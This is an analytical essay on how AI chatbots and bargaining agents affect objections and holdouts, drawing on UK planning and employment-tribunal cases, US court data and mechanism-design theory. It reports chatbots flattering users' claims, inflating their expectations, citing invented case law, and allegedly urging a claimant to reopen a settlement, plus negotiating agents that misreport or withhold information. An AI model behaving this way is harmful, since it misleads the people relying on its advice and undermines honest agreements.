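In Britain, people already use chatbots to write objections to building projects and claims against their employers. Sincere and feigned objections are harder to tell apart in these cases than in a laboratory, but the cases involve real people with something at stake, unlike Ali's votes, which had no human principals.

These cases are relevant to whether AI makes objecting easier and whether it changes what people expect to gain by refusing. They provide little evidence about demands that are hard to withdraw, because the chatbots mostly advise and draft, while the person still decides what to send and whether to accept an offer.

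### Planning objections for £45

Councils in England consult the public on planning applications, partly because residents may know things about an area that the applicant and the council do not. The Negotiator's *'Supercharged' AI-created nimbyism to jam planning* describes Objector, a service that helps residents respond. For £45, it scans an application for possible breaches of planning policy and writes objection letters and committee speeches within minutes. It also produces videos for lobbying councillors (Duck, 2026, *What impact is AI having on planning systems?*). A rival service sells letters for £99, and some campaign groups encourage their supporters to use ChatGPT.

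A chatbot can broaden an objection beyond a resident's own concerns. Longwall's *How AI is slowing down the planning system* describes a resident who opposed an application for 160 homes and mistakenly sent the council an entire ChatGPT conversation instead of the finished letter. ChatGPT had first drafted a letter linking the resident's concerns to planning policy. When the resident asked, "is there anything else you could add", ChatGPT suggested flood risk, heritage, community identity and the cumulative impact of development. The resident had apparently not been worried about any of these before.

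A resident who doesn't care about flooding but mentions it to stop the homes is raising a feigned objection. The homes might still make flooding worse, and a council can investigate that without knowing the resident's motives. Many planning grounds concern public facts of this kind. If a chatbot suggested that a landowner mention her childhood memories of the plot, her neighbours would have no similar way to check them. Unlike some participants in the die-roll experiments, the resident didn't ask ChatGPT to lie. It suggested four new grounds in response to an open question.

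Chatbots also make it easy for one person to write a great deal. Longwall reports that one resident sent more than 500 emails, all apparently written by AI, about one application for new homes in the Midlands. They included a 160-page critique, full of errors and irrelevant material, of the developer's 35-page transport statement. Duck cites a developer who says some individual schemes attract thousands of long objections based on similar templates. People who see a problem chose these examples. Neither writer compares the number of objections before and after chatbots became common, or gives the share of grounds that proved valid.

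### More objections, but no veto

Objectors in these cases have no veto, unlike the property owners in Buchanan and Tullock's zoning example, who can block a proposal by protesting in large enough numbers. Planning officers give a point the same weight whether they receive it once or dozens of times. A resident therefore has no consent to sell, and neither Longwall nor Duck describes anyone who demanded money to withdraw an objection. The planning cases are evidence of more objections on broader grounds, but not of people holding out for payment.

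The objections can still affect the outcome. Officers have to read and record all of them, which delays decisions. Duck also warns that many objections can sway elected councillors even when the points are weak. Sebastian Charles, a planning lawyer quoted by The Negotiator, fears that councillors could believe a convincing speech full of invented case law. A developer might change a scheme to avoid the delay or the political risk, so objectors have some bargaining power even without a veto.

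So far, officials have mainly responded by asking people to disclose their use of AI. The Planning Inspectorate, which handles planning appeals and examines major infrastructure projects, issued guidance in September 2024 and updated it in February 2026. Under the guidance, people who use AI to create or alter evidence must say which tool they used and for what, and take responsibility for the facts. The inspector examining a proposed hydrogen plant on Teesside wrote to all the parties to ask whether they had used AI. In a Wiltshire appeal, an inspector suspected that an objector had used AI without saying so, partly because the objector's document would have been a major undertaking even for an experienced planning consultant. He wrote that undeclared use would amount to "unreasonable behaviour".

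The guidance does not cover the ordinary applications that councils decide, though Longwall wants the government to extend it to them. A reader who commented on Longwall's article doubted that people could follow the guidance, because they often draft with AI over several sessions and cannot label which passages it wrote. An officer also couldn't learn from a disclosure whether the objector cares about flooding. But disclosure might discourage people from sending claims they haven't read, since they would have to vouch for them.

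The government is also giving planning officers AI tools of their own. The housing ministry's *Using AI to support planning decisions* (MHCLG, 2026) describes a prototype, developed with Google DeepMind and the company Faculty, that is on trial in Dorset, Camden and Barnet. It identifies the policies and constraints relevant to an application, and the ministry hopes it will cut the time councils take to decide on home extensions and similar projects from eight weeks to four. Another tool, Extract, turns old planning documents into usable data and is available to every council in England. Officers still make the decisions. These tools could free up time for reading objections, but the ministry does not present either as a way to judge whether an objection is sincere.

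### Why a refused settlement resembles a veto

Employment disputes are closer to the question of holdouts because a settlement needs both sides' consent, as under a unanimity rule with two parties. A worker who wants to bring a tribunal claim must usually first notify Acas, a public body that tries to help the worker and the employer reach an agreement. Acas can continue to conciliate after the worker files a claim. If the two sides don't settle, their fallback is a tribunal hearing, and neither knows what the tribunal will decide.

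Refusing an offer costs a worker little money. Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims* reports that bringing a claim is free and that tribunals rarely order the loser to pay the other side's costs. The main drawback is the time a claim takes. Cases that ended in April 2026 had taken an average of 59.6 weeks, according to an insurer's analysis in Legal Futures' *Employment Tribunal backlogs hit new highs as receipts rise and disposals fall*.

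Several lawyers say that chatbots make workers refuse reasonable offers. The law firm Penningtons Law argues in *Generative AI in the Employment Tribunal* (2026) that chatbots tend to endorse a worker's account and turn modest misunderstandings into serious breaches of the law. Workers who have nobody to check this with may believe that they have strong, valuable cases, reject early offers made through Acas, and take weak claims to a tribunal. Elaine Huttley, a partner at another firm, says in Irwin Mitchell's *Lawyers Say AI-driven Complaints Raise Unrealistic Hopes, Deepening Workplace Divides* (2025) that AI sometimes gets the law wrong but more often exaggerates how badly the employer behaved and how much the worker might win.

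An AI that tends to agree with people may therefore concede too soon when bargaining with the other side, but encourage a worker to refuse when advising her.

Irwin Mitchell also surveyed 200 human resources professionals. Sixty per cent suspected that an employee had used AI in at least one grievance (a formal complaint to the employer). One in three had been involved in a tribunal claim or other litigation for which they believed the employee had used AI to prepare. Fifty-two per cent said AI-drafted grievances were harder to resolve, and blamed legalistic language and a lack of personal context. The respondents were reporting suspicions, and people notice AI most easily when a document is long and stilted, so they may have missed its use in well-written complaints that employers settled quickly.

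*AI-assisted complaints fuel workplace disputes as new employment laws loom* (Scottish Legal News, 2026) reports on a newer survey, of 501 employers. Among employers that had seen an increase in disputes over bullying, harassment or discrimination, 33% named AI-written complaints as a contributing factor. The other two thirds did not, even though employers in this group were the most likely to be looking for a cause. Gallagher, the company behind the survey, sells insurance and risk advice to businesses.

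### What the official figures show

Tribunals are receiving many more claims than they can handle. The table gives the official figures for single claims, which one person brings alone. The annual figures come from Workplace Journal's *Employment tribunal caseload hits record high in 2025/26* (2026) and Penningtons Law, and the later ones from the government's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026). Percentages are changes from the same period a year earlier.

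| Period | Claims received | Claims closed | Open at the end |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 50,000 (+39%) | 26,000 (−12%) | 64,000 (+55%) |
| April to June 2026 | 14,000 (+28%) | 6,100 (−6%) | 70,000 (+51%) |

The 39% rise implies that tribunals received about 36,000 claims in the previous year. The first published figure was 42,000, and the difference probably reflects later corrections for double counting. *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* estimates that the number of open claims may still be about 3% too high. Even if claims had stayed at 36,000 in 2025–26, the backlog would have grown by about 10,000, because the tribunals closed only 26,000 cases. The extra claims therefore account for more than half of the backlog's growth, but far from all of it.

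Acas's *Early conciliation and employment tribunal data for England, Scotland, and Wales* gives settlement figures for cases that ended after the worker had filed a tribunal claim, grouped by the quarter in which they ended. The last column is approximate because it is calculated from Acas's other figures.

| Quarter | Settled through Acas | Withdrawn | Ended without a hearing | Settled, as a share of all outcomes |
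|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| January to March 2025 | 4,611 | 1,908 | 77% | 54% |
| April to June 2025 | 3,827 | 1,355 | 79% | 58% |
| July to September 2025 | 3,572 | 1,497 | 79% | 56% |
| October to December 2025 | 3,767 | 1,420 | 79% | 57% |
| January to March 2026 | 3,683 | 1,644 | 80% | 55% |

Settlements and the total number of cases that ended both fell by about a fifth over the year, so the share that settled hardly changed. If chatbots were making many workers refuse good offers, this share might fall, but only after a delay. Most of these cases probably began about a year before they ended, and settlements usually come sooner than hearings. Workers who have refused an offer may still be among the 70,000 waiting, and the figures will not include them until their cases end.

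Acas's figures for early conciliation avoid most of that problem because they follow the disputes that began in each quarter. About 10% of those begun in the last quarter of 2025 ended in an Acas settlement, the same as a year earlier, and 68% had not led to a tribunal claim, compared with 69% a year earlier. Among disputes that involved discrimination or whistleblowing, the share settled fell from about 12% to 11%. An effect of AI might appear first in these disputes, because the law is complicated and a chatbot has more to add, but a fall of one percentage point could have many causes.

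There are also more disputes to settle. Individual workers sent Acas 39,822 notifications in the first quarter of 2026, 25% more than a year earlier, and notifications about discrimination or whistleblowing rose by 42%. Even if the same share of disputes settled, the tribunals would have more to decide. But Acas's count of the tribunal claims that followed fell by 12% over the same period, which is hard to reconcile with the tribunals' own figures. The two bodies may be counting claims at different stages of processing.

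### How strong the case against chatbots is

Most of the people who blame chatbots act for employers or sell them advice. Their reports may still be true, and some include details that are easy to check. In one case that Penningtons Law defended, a claimant cited 46 legal cases. Nine did not exist, and the other 37 did not support his points. When the firm pointed this out, he submitted a further document that cited another invented case, and the tribunal ordered him to pay several thousand pounds in costs. But a firm that represents employers sees the claimants who continue their claims, and it has an interest in describing its clients' offers as reasonable.

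Judges have less at stake, and many also suspect AI. Irish Legal News' *Britain* quotes the minutes of a March 2026 meeting, which record a shared view among judges that AI was probably behind more complex claims and "inflated schedules of loss", the lists of compensation claimants want. However, EconoTimes' *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings* (2026) reports that at the same meeting Judge Barry Clarke, president of the employment tribunals in England and Wales, called the link with complexity anecdotal and said there was no obvious explanation for the rise in claims.

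The sharpest change is in applications for interim relief. 42BR's *AI-generated claims for interim relief are clogging up the employment tribunals* explains that people who say they were dismissed for one of a few reasons, such as whistleblowing or trade union activity, can apply for an order that the employer keep paying them until the full hearing. Tribunals used to receive about 20 applications a year in total, and most offices now receive about 20 a month. An order would greatly strengthen a worker's position in settlement talks, because the employer would be paying wages during a delay that might last more than a year. But tribunals rarely grant interim relief, and in June 2026 the presidents issued guidance that lets tribunals limit the documents they consider. The sudden increase is hard to explain without a new source of advice, though nobody has counted how many applicants used a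 chatbot.

Other causes explain part of the pressure on employment tribunals. Discrimination and whistleblowing claims made up 60% of the total in October 2025, compared with about 30% ten to fifteen years earlier, according to the Employment Tribunals National User Group's *Minutes of the National User Group meeting* (2025). Some of that shift probably came before chatbots. These claims take longer to hear, which delays other cases. didlaw's *The latest news from the National Employment Tribunal User Group* (2026) reports that the tribunals also tried to recruit the equivalent of 36 full-time judges and found 25.5. According to Irwin Mitchell's *Employment Tribunals in crisis*, more workers have had to represent themselves since the government cut legal aid for employment cases.

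New legislation will make the effect of AI harder to isolate. From January 2027, workers will be able to claim unfair dismissal after six months in a job instead of two years, and the law will no longer cap their compensation. The government expects its reforms to bring 17% more cases, according to Osborne Clarke's *Employment and pensions*. Removing the cap also raises the value of some claims, so a worker could have good reason to refuse an offer in 2027 that she should have accepted in 2026.

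### Overconfidence or strategy

A worker who refuses a good offer may be holding out, or she may not know that it is good. Suppose a dismissed worker has a 30% chance of winning £20,000 at a hearing. Ignoring time and stress, the hearing is worth £6,000 to her on average. It would cost the employer £12,000 on average, including, say, £6,000 in legal fees. Both would do better to settle for any amount between £6,000 and £12,000, so if the employer offers £8,000, that is a good offer.

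If she knows her chances and refuses £8,000 because she hopes for £10,000, she is a strategic holdout. She will accept it if she becomes convinced that the employer won't pay more. But if a chatbot has persuaded her that her chance of winning is 70%, she thinks the hearing is worth £14,000, which is more than the employer would ever pay. She refuses £8,000 and would refuse £12,000 as well. Her objection is sincere, because she believes that the deal would leave her worse off than going to the hearing.

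The overconfident worker can do more damage than the strategic holdout. The holdout takes a larger share of the gain from settling and only sometimes destroys that gain, whereas overconfidence leaves no price that both sides would accept. The overconfident worker also hurts herself, because she gives up £8,000 for a hearing worth £6,000 to her on average. The employer pays £6,000 in fees that a settlement would have avoided.

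The two also respond to different remedies. A neutral estimate of her chances could persuade the overconfident worker to negotiate again, but not the holdout, who already knows her chances. The tribunals already offer mediation by a judge, and 72% of these mediations succeed, according to the National User Group's minutes. Because both sides have to agree to take part, the figure probably overstates how well mediation would work with the most stubborn claimants. A firm final offer should persuade the holdout to settle, but not the overconfident worker.

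Researchers could look at what happens after claimants refuse offers across many cases. Holdouts should tend to settle shortly before the hearing, once waiting no longer helps them. Overconfident claimants should more often go through with the hearing and receive less than the offer they refused. The lawyers' accounts fit overconfidence better. Penningtons Law describes people who believe in weak claims and take them to a tribunal, and Huttley talks of unrealistic expectations. Neither describes a worker who knew that an offer was good and used a chatbot to get a better one, although an employer's lawyer would have trouble recognising such a person.

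An experiment offers some support for the idea that AI makes people surer of themselves. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), researchers asked 314 people six difficult questions about films. Participants without access to AI declined to answer 36% of the time, while those who could consult it almost never did. The effect persisted when the researchers paid for accuracy and when the AI's advice was wrong. Film trivia is very different from a dispute with one's own employer, in which people may already overrate their case before they ask anyone.

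### Evidence from American courts

No British figures link AI use to whether a dispute settles, and the nearest evidence is American. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) studied more than 4.5 million civil cases in the federal courts. The share involving someone without a lawyer had been about 11% for years but reached 16.8% in 2025. MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* reports that roughly 20% of these cases settled before AI tools became widely available, and about 23% have settled since. Judges dismissed about 60% before and 63% after.

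So settlement became slightly more common while chatbots were supposedly obstructing it. This counts against a large effect, but doesn't rule one out. Shah and Levy compare time periods and don't separate people who used AI from people who didn't. Chatbots may have brought in new claimants with small, routine claims that are easy to settle, which could hide a growing reluctance to settle among other claimants. Court records also don't show which offers people refused.

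Better evidence that AI increased the number of cases comes from American federal courts. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) compares ordinary litigants there with prisoners, who have much less access to chatbots. From 2005 to 2022, the share of ordinary cases with a self-represented party stayed between 9.5% and 12.1%. By 2025, there were 62% more of these cases than in 2019, while the number of ordinary cases in which every party had a lawyer had fallen by 3%. Britain has no comparable study, and its employment tribunals differ from American federal courts in fees, rules and types of claim.

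Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, came closest to identifying individual users. The study checked 12,842 complaints that people filed without a lawyer for signs of AI, mostly writing patterns that were rare before ChatGPT. Among complaints that did not use a standard court form, the share with these signs was about 14 percentage points higher after ChatGPT's release than before. Complaints with these signs cited more legal authorities than the others but fared worse in court.

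| Result | Signs of AI | No signs of AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Dismissed | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39% |
| Won by the person who sued | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The last two rows come from MLex, and Cohen-Sasson takes the difference in wins to show only that AI gave no advantage. People who turn to AI may have weaker cases to begin with, so the table does not prove that AI made their complaints worse. It does suggest that a polished document is a poor guide to the strength of the claim, and a person who relies on that polish could become overconfident. In the cases studied, the complaints with signs of AI also came disproportionately from people who had not sued before, and someone with no experience of court has little basis for doubting a document full of citations.

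New England Biz Law Update (2026) reports that people without lawyers settle employment cases far less often than people with them, and attributes this to procedural errors and unrealistic expectations about damages. When these cases are decided on the merits, employers win more than 40 for every one a worker wins. Strategic holdouts who knew those odds would settle before a decision. But lawyers also turn down weak cases, so people who represent themselves would lose more often even if they judged their chances perfectly.

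American lawyers have also begun to describe the problem among their own clients, whom they have less reason to discredit than their opponents, though they do have an interest in clients trusting them over a chatbot. In Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks*, they say that clients who consult AI have unrealistic expectations and second-guess their counsel more often. In an extreme case, mentioned in Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*, an insurer has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT convinced a woman to dismiss her lawyer and reopen a disability claim she had already settled. If the allegation is true, AI can lead people to reopen settlements as well as reject them.

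### When refusing is the right decision

Chatbots may also help people turn down offers that are too low. Suppose the dismissed worker has a 60% chance of winning £20,000, which makes a hearing worth £12,000 to her. Without advice, she might guess that her claim is worth £5,000 and accept £8,000. If a chatbot correctly tells her that her case is strong, she will refuse, and the employer's lawyer may complain that AI has made her unreasonable. The offer, refusal and complaint would look the same if the chatbot had made her overconfident.

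Employers usually have professional advice, which many workers lack. Despite its criticism, Penningtons Law acknowledges that AI may reduce this imbalance and that the tribunals' own rules aim to put the parties on an equal footing. Danielle Parsons, an employment partner at Irwin Mitchell, told Scottish Legal News that AI could help workers who can't afford a lawyer. She added that the tribunals' delays began before generative AI and that AI was not their main cause. According to EconoTimes's summary, a Work Rights Centre report also says that AI may help workers understand their rights, though unfocused claims add to the tribunals' work.

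The same argument applies to planning. Hannah George, a co-founder of Objector, says the service "levels the playing field" for residents who cannot afford a planning consultant. Duck agrees that developers have long had professional help that residents lacked, and that AI has narrowed the gap. A resident who knows that a field floods every winter, but not which policy makes that relevant, may need this kind of help. That resident's letter could improve the decision even if many other letters waste the council's time.

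People often seem to use AI when they face a stronger opponent. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examined Reddit posts about using AI for legal problems and found that 44.4% of the disputes set an ordinary person against a company or institution. Posters reported good results less often when the other side had more formal legal representation. These results are self-reported, and people who lost may be less inclined to post, but the pattern suggests that AI has not removed the advantage of having a lawyer.

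Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* challenges the gloomy interpretation of the American figures. Its author, who had previously argued that there was little evidence that legal technology helps people, thinks Shah and Levy's results hint that AI may be helping people reach court without a lawyer, which would make the increase in cases partly a success. MLex's figures partly support this view. If AI had brought in mostly hopeless claims, the share that settled would probably have fallen sharply as the number of cases rose, since defendants have little reason to pay someone who is bound to lose. But some defendants pay to be rid of a weak claim, so a settlement doesn't prove that the claim was sound.

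To find out which workers were right to refuse, researchers would need to know whether each worker had used AI, and to compare the last offer the worker rejected with what the tribunal awarded. The British government has suspended its annual figures on who had a lawyer and how much compensation tribunals awarded while it moves cases to a new computer system. Acas conciliators hear many of the offers, but Acas publishes only whether a case settled.

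## The proposal to let AI agents bargain away objections at scale

AI made it cheaper to object in the British cases, and some writers expect it to make agreement cheaper too. They build on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that a factory and its neighbours could settle a dispute over smoke by themselves if bargaining cost nothing. Whichever side cared more would pay the other to give way, and both would be better off. Real neighbours seldom do this because it costs too much to find everyone affected, agree on terms and enforce the deal.

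### The case for cheap bargaining

Krier (2025), in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, argues that personal AI agents could remove most of these costs. Seb Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind and wrote the essay in a personal capacity. In one of the essay's examples, the agent of a family with an asthmatic child sets a price for diesel trucks using their street, and each truck's agent decides whether to pay or take another route. In another, a developer who wants to put up an ugly building has to find a price every nearby homeowner would accept. If that price is more than the site is worth to the developer, nothing gets built. Otherwise the project goes ahead and the residents receive compensation.

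Each homeowner would then have a veto, unlike today's planning objectors in England, and so something to hold out with.

Krier expects that some residents would name absurd prices, and suggests several safeguards. Homeowners could pool their agents in a bargaining club that makes the developer a single offer. People who habitually claim very high values could pay a regular fee based on the figure they claim. Any group that vetoes a project could have to reimburse everyone else for their losses. Krier still concedes that agents taking part in politics could enable "digital NIMBYism at unprecedented scale" (NIMBY, or "not in my back yard", means local opposition to building), and that minorities might extract concessions from majorities by threatening to block what they want.

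Agents could also make demands firmer. Krier imagines 10,000 residents whose agents instantly form a coalition and tell a polluting factory that their price is "non-negotiable". This might protect people who now have little bargaining power. But the demand is also binding, so two such coalitions with incompatible prices would reach an impasse.

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, are more cautious. They expect agents to make it much cheaper to learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and check that people keep to them, but they consider the overall effect on welfare an open question. They do not analyse holdouts, and the closest they come is noting that Disney bought the land for Walt Disney World anonymously so that sellers could not raise their prices.

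Many of the proposed gains come from competition, since an agent can compare thousands of sellers at almost no cost. That doesn't help a buyer who needs every plot on a site. Kominers and Weyl (2010), in *Concordance among Holdouts*, explain that adding sellers of the same thing pushes prices down towards cost, but adding owners who each hold an essential piece of one thing raises their combined price until no sale is possible.

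### Why a bargaining club isn't enough

In Krier's bargaining club, each homeowner privately enters the least they would accept, and software combines the figures into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. Krier argues that homeowners then do best by entering their true minimum, because everyone receives the same price, so a higher figure would not raise their own payment and could only prevent the deal.

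Whether an owner can gain by exaggerating her minimum depends on how the software sets the price. Suppose three landowners value their plots at 100 each and the buyer can pay up to 390 in total. If all three must receive the same price, and it must meet everyone's stated minimum, the highest minimum sets the price. An owner who enters 125 while her neighbours enter 100 raises the price to 125 for all three. The total is 375, so the buyer accepts, and she gains 25 by exaggerating.

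The club could prevent this by setting a price that no owner's figure can influence, such as a fixed offer of 130 a plot. Owners would then have no reason to lie. But an owner who values her plot at 160 would refuse, even though payments of 170, 110 and 110 would suit everyone. Kominers and Weyl make the same point about take-it-or-leave-it offers in general. To be sure that nobody refuses, the buyer has to offer each seller the highest value that any seller might have.

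### Why agreement becomes less likely as the group grows

Redesigning the bargaining process cannot solve this problem for a large group. *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (Mailath and Postlewaite, 1990) studies projects that need everyone's agreement, when each person's value for the project is known only to them. Mailath and Postlewaite prove that, under mild conditions, the chance that the group approves a worthwhile project approaches zero as the group grows. They also give an example in which this happens even though everyone knows that the project is worthwhile.

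Suppose a village is considering a flood wall that would cost £400 per household. Each household values the wall at between £0 and £1,000, with every amount equally likely and each household's value independent of the others'. Households value it at £500 on average, so in a large village the wall is almost certainly worth building.

If every household had to pay 0.4, about 40% would have a sincere objection, because the wall is worth less than that to them. They would need to pay less, and households that value the wall more would need to pay more. But a household that values the wall at 0.9 will admit it only if giving a lower figure might stop the wall from being built. That is a real risk in a village of three households, but in a village of a thousand, one household's answer almost never decides the outcome, so it can claim that the wall is worthless to it and expect to get the wall anyway.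 All the others have the same reason to understate. The village can therefore collect only what a household with a value of zero would pay, which is nothing.

*Strength in Numbers* (Xi and Xie, 2021) sets out the standard formula for how much an organiser can collect without giving anyone a reason to lie. In this example, a household with value v adds 2v − 1 to the expected budget, which is its value v minus 1 − v for the discounts that stop keener households from pretending to have the same value. Across all households, 2v − 1 averages zero. To raise 0.4 per household, the village can build only when values are unusually high, averaging 0.7, because 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4. As the village grows, its average value settles close to 0.5, so this almost never happens.

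The table gives the results of this calculation. The last column shows the best result any voluntary scheme can achieve if the households have to cover the cost themselves.

| Households | Chance that the wall is worth its cost | Highest possible chance that they build it |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 68% | 41% |
| 3 | 72% | 29% |
| 5 | 78% | 15% |
| 10 | 86% | 3.4% |
| 20 | 94% | 0.2% |

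Cheaper bargaining would not improve these figures, because the calculation already assumes that talking, drafting and enforcement are free. The motive to understate prevents agreement, and it would remain even if an agent negotiated for a fraction of a penny.

The result depends on the cost rising with the number of people. Xi and Xie show that if the total cost grows faster than the square root of the group's size, the chance of agreement falls to zero, and if it grows more slowly, a scheme can come close to full efficiency. For example, 10,000 households with the same range of values could pay for a shared warning system that cost £10,000 in total, or £1 each, about nine times out of ten. They would essentially never pay for a wall at £400 each. Compensation for everyone near a building site or a factory also rises with the number of people, so Krier's main examples are among the difficult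 cases.

The result does not seem to depend on better knowledge of the group either. *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms* (2026) examines a scheme designed to hold up when the organiser is unsure how values are distributed, and finds that the chance of providing a shared good again falls towards zero as the group grows.

### What AI agents could change

The theorem assumes that nobody else can tell what a decision is worth to a person. AI could make that less true by checking people's claims. Krier gives the example of an airline that cannot tell whether a passenger's nut allergy is life-threatening or mild, so it applies one rule to everyone. An agent could pass on proof from a doctor without revealing the rest of the medical record.

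Even rough estimates would help. Suppose an AI system could use public records to sort the households correctly into five bands by how much they value the wall, from 0–0.2 up to 0.8–1, and charge each household the bottom figure of its band. The payments would average 0.4, enough to cover the wall, and nobody would pay more than the wall was worth to them. The village wouldn't have to ask anyone for a value, so nobody could gain by lying.

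But everyone still has a veto. If each household had a 1% chance of being placed one band too high by the system, those misplaced would have a sincere reason to refuse. A village of 100 households would then get everyone's consent only about 37% of the time, and a village of 1,000 almost never. Current agents are far less accurate than that, at least about tastes, as Anthropic's book market showed.

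Xi and Xie describe another possible solution. If people's values are related, and the organiser knows exactly how, the organiser can check each person's report against the others'. For instance, neighbours on the same flood plain probably face similar risks. AI might be good at finding such patterns, but the organiser can learn little from them about an attachment that only one person has.

Agents that refuse to misreport would also help. If all the agents told the truth, the village could charge each household 80% of its value and cover the cost. But a household could still lie to its own agent. By claiming a value of 0.1 instead of 0.9, it would cut its bill from 0.72 to 0.08.

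Developers cannot assume that agents will be truthful even when honesty is in their interest. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* reports an experiment in which two language models bid in an auction whose rules make it best to bid exactly what the item is worth. One model did so in all 30 trials, while the other did so in only one, although its bids were usually close. The paper also proposes software that checks whether agents' messages follow the rules of a negotiation. This software could catch an offer made out of turn, but it could not detect that an owner had invented a childhood attachment.

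AI could also make misreporting worse. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to start negotiations earlier, run many at once and keep going for longer, because negotiating won't take up a person's time. The researchers also say agents may withhold information to get better prices. Krier counts agents' lack of fatigue and social awkwardness among their advantages, but fatigue and awkwardness may be part of what stops people from holding out in person.

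The theorem assumes that people misreport whenever they would gain by it. Real people are often more honest, as the die-roll experiments showed, so villagers who negotiate for themselves might well build the wall. If agents weaken that honesty, real groups could behave more as the theorem predicts.

### An AI system that acts only when everyone agrees

The same difficulty arises if someone tells an AI system to act only with the consent of everyone affected. In *The Axiom of Consent*, Farzulla (2026) proposes such a principle: "No entity should be bound by a commitment it did not authorize." Each person's standing depends on their stake, meaning how much the decision could affect them. A decision passes if the people who consent hold at least a share θ of the total stake. The principle requires unanimity (θ = 1). Farzulla treats any lower threshold as a practical compromise that binds some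 people without their consent.

An AI system might run the shared heating in a block of ten flats and be allowed to change the schedule only if all ten households agree. Any household affected by a change would then have a veto, however small its stake, so someone who wanted to be paid for agreeing wouldn't have to exaggerate the harm.

At a lower threshold, exaggerating one's stake becomes useful. Suppose a change needs the consent of 60% of the total stake, and each of ten households has a stake of 1. A single objector holds only 10% and cannot block the change. But if the objector successfully claims a stake of 7, the other nine households hold just 9 of 16, or 56%, and the change fails.

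Farzulla does not claim to have solved either problem. He recommends measuring stakes from evidence that others can audit, and perhaps capping them, but leaves the design of rules that reward honest reporting to other research. On holdouts, Farzulla would let institutions use a lower threshold where unanimity is impractical, as long as they do not claim that everyone consented.

The heating system would also need rules for silence, delegated consent and emergencies. Farzulla argues that silence does not establish consent, so under unanimity one unanswered message could stop the change. A yes from a resident's AI delegate should count only if the resident's authorisation covers it and has not expired. In an emergency, the operator could lower the threshold for agreement, but should record the reason, set an end date and consider a remedy for the residents it overrode.

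Keeping the old schedule because one household refused is also a decision, and it leaves people in the coldest flats with an arrangement they may never have accepted either. Requiring unanimous consent therefore favours the households that benefit from the present arrangement. If the operator also lets the system offer money for consent, those households have a reason to refuse at first.

### What each remedy costs someone with a real objection

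Most remedies for holdouts make refusing less rewarding or less effective, and they can hurt people who refuse for good reason. Suppose a buyer offers the three landowners from the earlier example 390 in total. Two value their plots at 100. The third says hers is worth 160 to her and asks for 170, which would leave 110 for each neighbour. The table compares her gain or loss if she is telling the truth with her gain if the plot is worth only 100 to her. An equal split would give each owner 130, so a gain of 30 in the second case means she gets nothing extra by pretending.

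| Remedy | Her plot is truly worth 160 | She is pretending |
|---|---:|---:|
| All-but-one rule with equal prices | −30 | +30 |
| A vote on her own request | +10 | +70 |
| The same vote, with a charge of 40 for asking | 0 (no sale) | +30 |
| Objections count only with proof | +10 with proof, −30 without | +30 |
| Equal shares, and anyone who blocks the sale compensates the others | −30 | +30 |
| Shares based on an accurate outside valuation | +13 | +30 |
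| A shared mediator who believes what owners say | +10 | +70 |

An all-but-one rule removes the reward for binding demands, because no single vote is essential, but it also lets the group overrule a sincere objector. It does little to solve the problem of private values in a large group. If ten households must each pay 0.4 for the flood wall, the chance that all ten want it at that price is 0.6%, and the chance that at least nine do is only 4.6%.

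Putting the objector's own request to a vote is the gentlest remedy, because she keeps her veto and may get what she needs. Such a vote would have prevented the failures in Ali's main experiment, where the proposer often left the requested compromise off the ballot. It would also identify someone who rejects even the deal she asked for, but not a pretender, who would gladly accept her own inflated request.

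A charge for objecting can have the opposite of its intended effect. The sincere owner gains only 10 by selling at 170, while the pretender gets 40 more than she would from an equal split. Any charge between 10 and 40 would deter the sincere owner but not the pretender. Charges make more sense against mass objections that take no effort to write and matter little to the people who send them. Shahidi and colleagues expect online platforms to introduce fees for a similar reason, once agents can produce posts and applications in bulk.

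A homeowner who had to prove her loss could show the cost of moving a workshop or adapting a new house for a disabled relative. AI could make such evidence cheaper to gather and check. Disclosure rules like those of Britain's Planning Inspectorate would not provide that evidence. Requiring strict proof would protect homeowners against financial losses better than against personal ones, such as the loss of a childhood home.

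Kominers and Weyl propose a formula instead. Someone else sets each owner's share of the price in advance. An owner can still change the group's decision, but has to pay for the harm to the others. With equal shares of 130, our owner would have to pay 60 to block the sale, because each of her two neighbours would miss out on a gain of 30. If her plot is worth 160 to her, she does better to sell and lose 30. If it is worth 200, she would lose 70 by selling, so she pays the 60 and stays. Staying is efficient in that case, since the three plots are worth 400 to their owners and only 390 to the buyer, but she has to pay to keep her own land.

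Better valuations make the formula much fairer. If an assessor correctly sets the owners' shares in proportion to 160, 100 and 100, the owner who values her plot at 160 receives about 173 and each neighbour about 108, so everyone gains. The mechanism in a 2011 version of Kominers and Weyl's paper guarantees each owner at least the best estimate of their value that can be made from other people's information. An owner's own claims cannot raise that estimate, so she gains nothing by exaggerating, but she loses out if nobody else knows how much the plot means to her.

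People may also compete to influence the formula. Winn and McCarter (2016) ran laboratory land sales in which some buyers could force a sale at a fair market price. Participants in these sales lost 18.6% of the available gain because they spent money on influencing the official price. They lost about the same share, 18.1%, when sales were voluntary and the buyer had no alternative site. AI agents might draw more people into that contest over the price by making it cheaper to enter.

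A shared mediator can look for trades that separate agents miss, such as the late handover, and the single coordinator in *Worse Together* usually did better than separate agents. But the mediator must rely on what people tell it, and Mailath and Postlewaite's theorem applies to mediated schemes too. An owner with a real objection also has to reveal her lowest price to a system that does not work for her alone. Shahidi and colleagues warn that an agent supplied by a trading platform may steer people towards the platform's interests, so owners would have good reason to distrust a mediator provided by the buyer.

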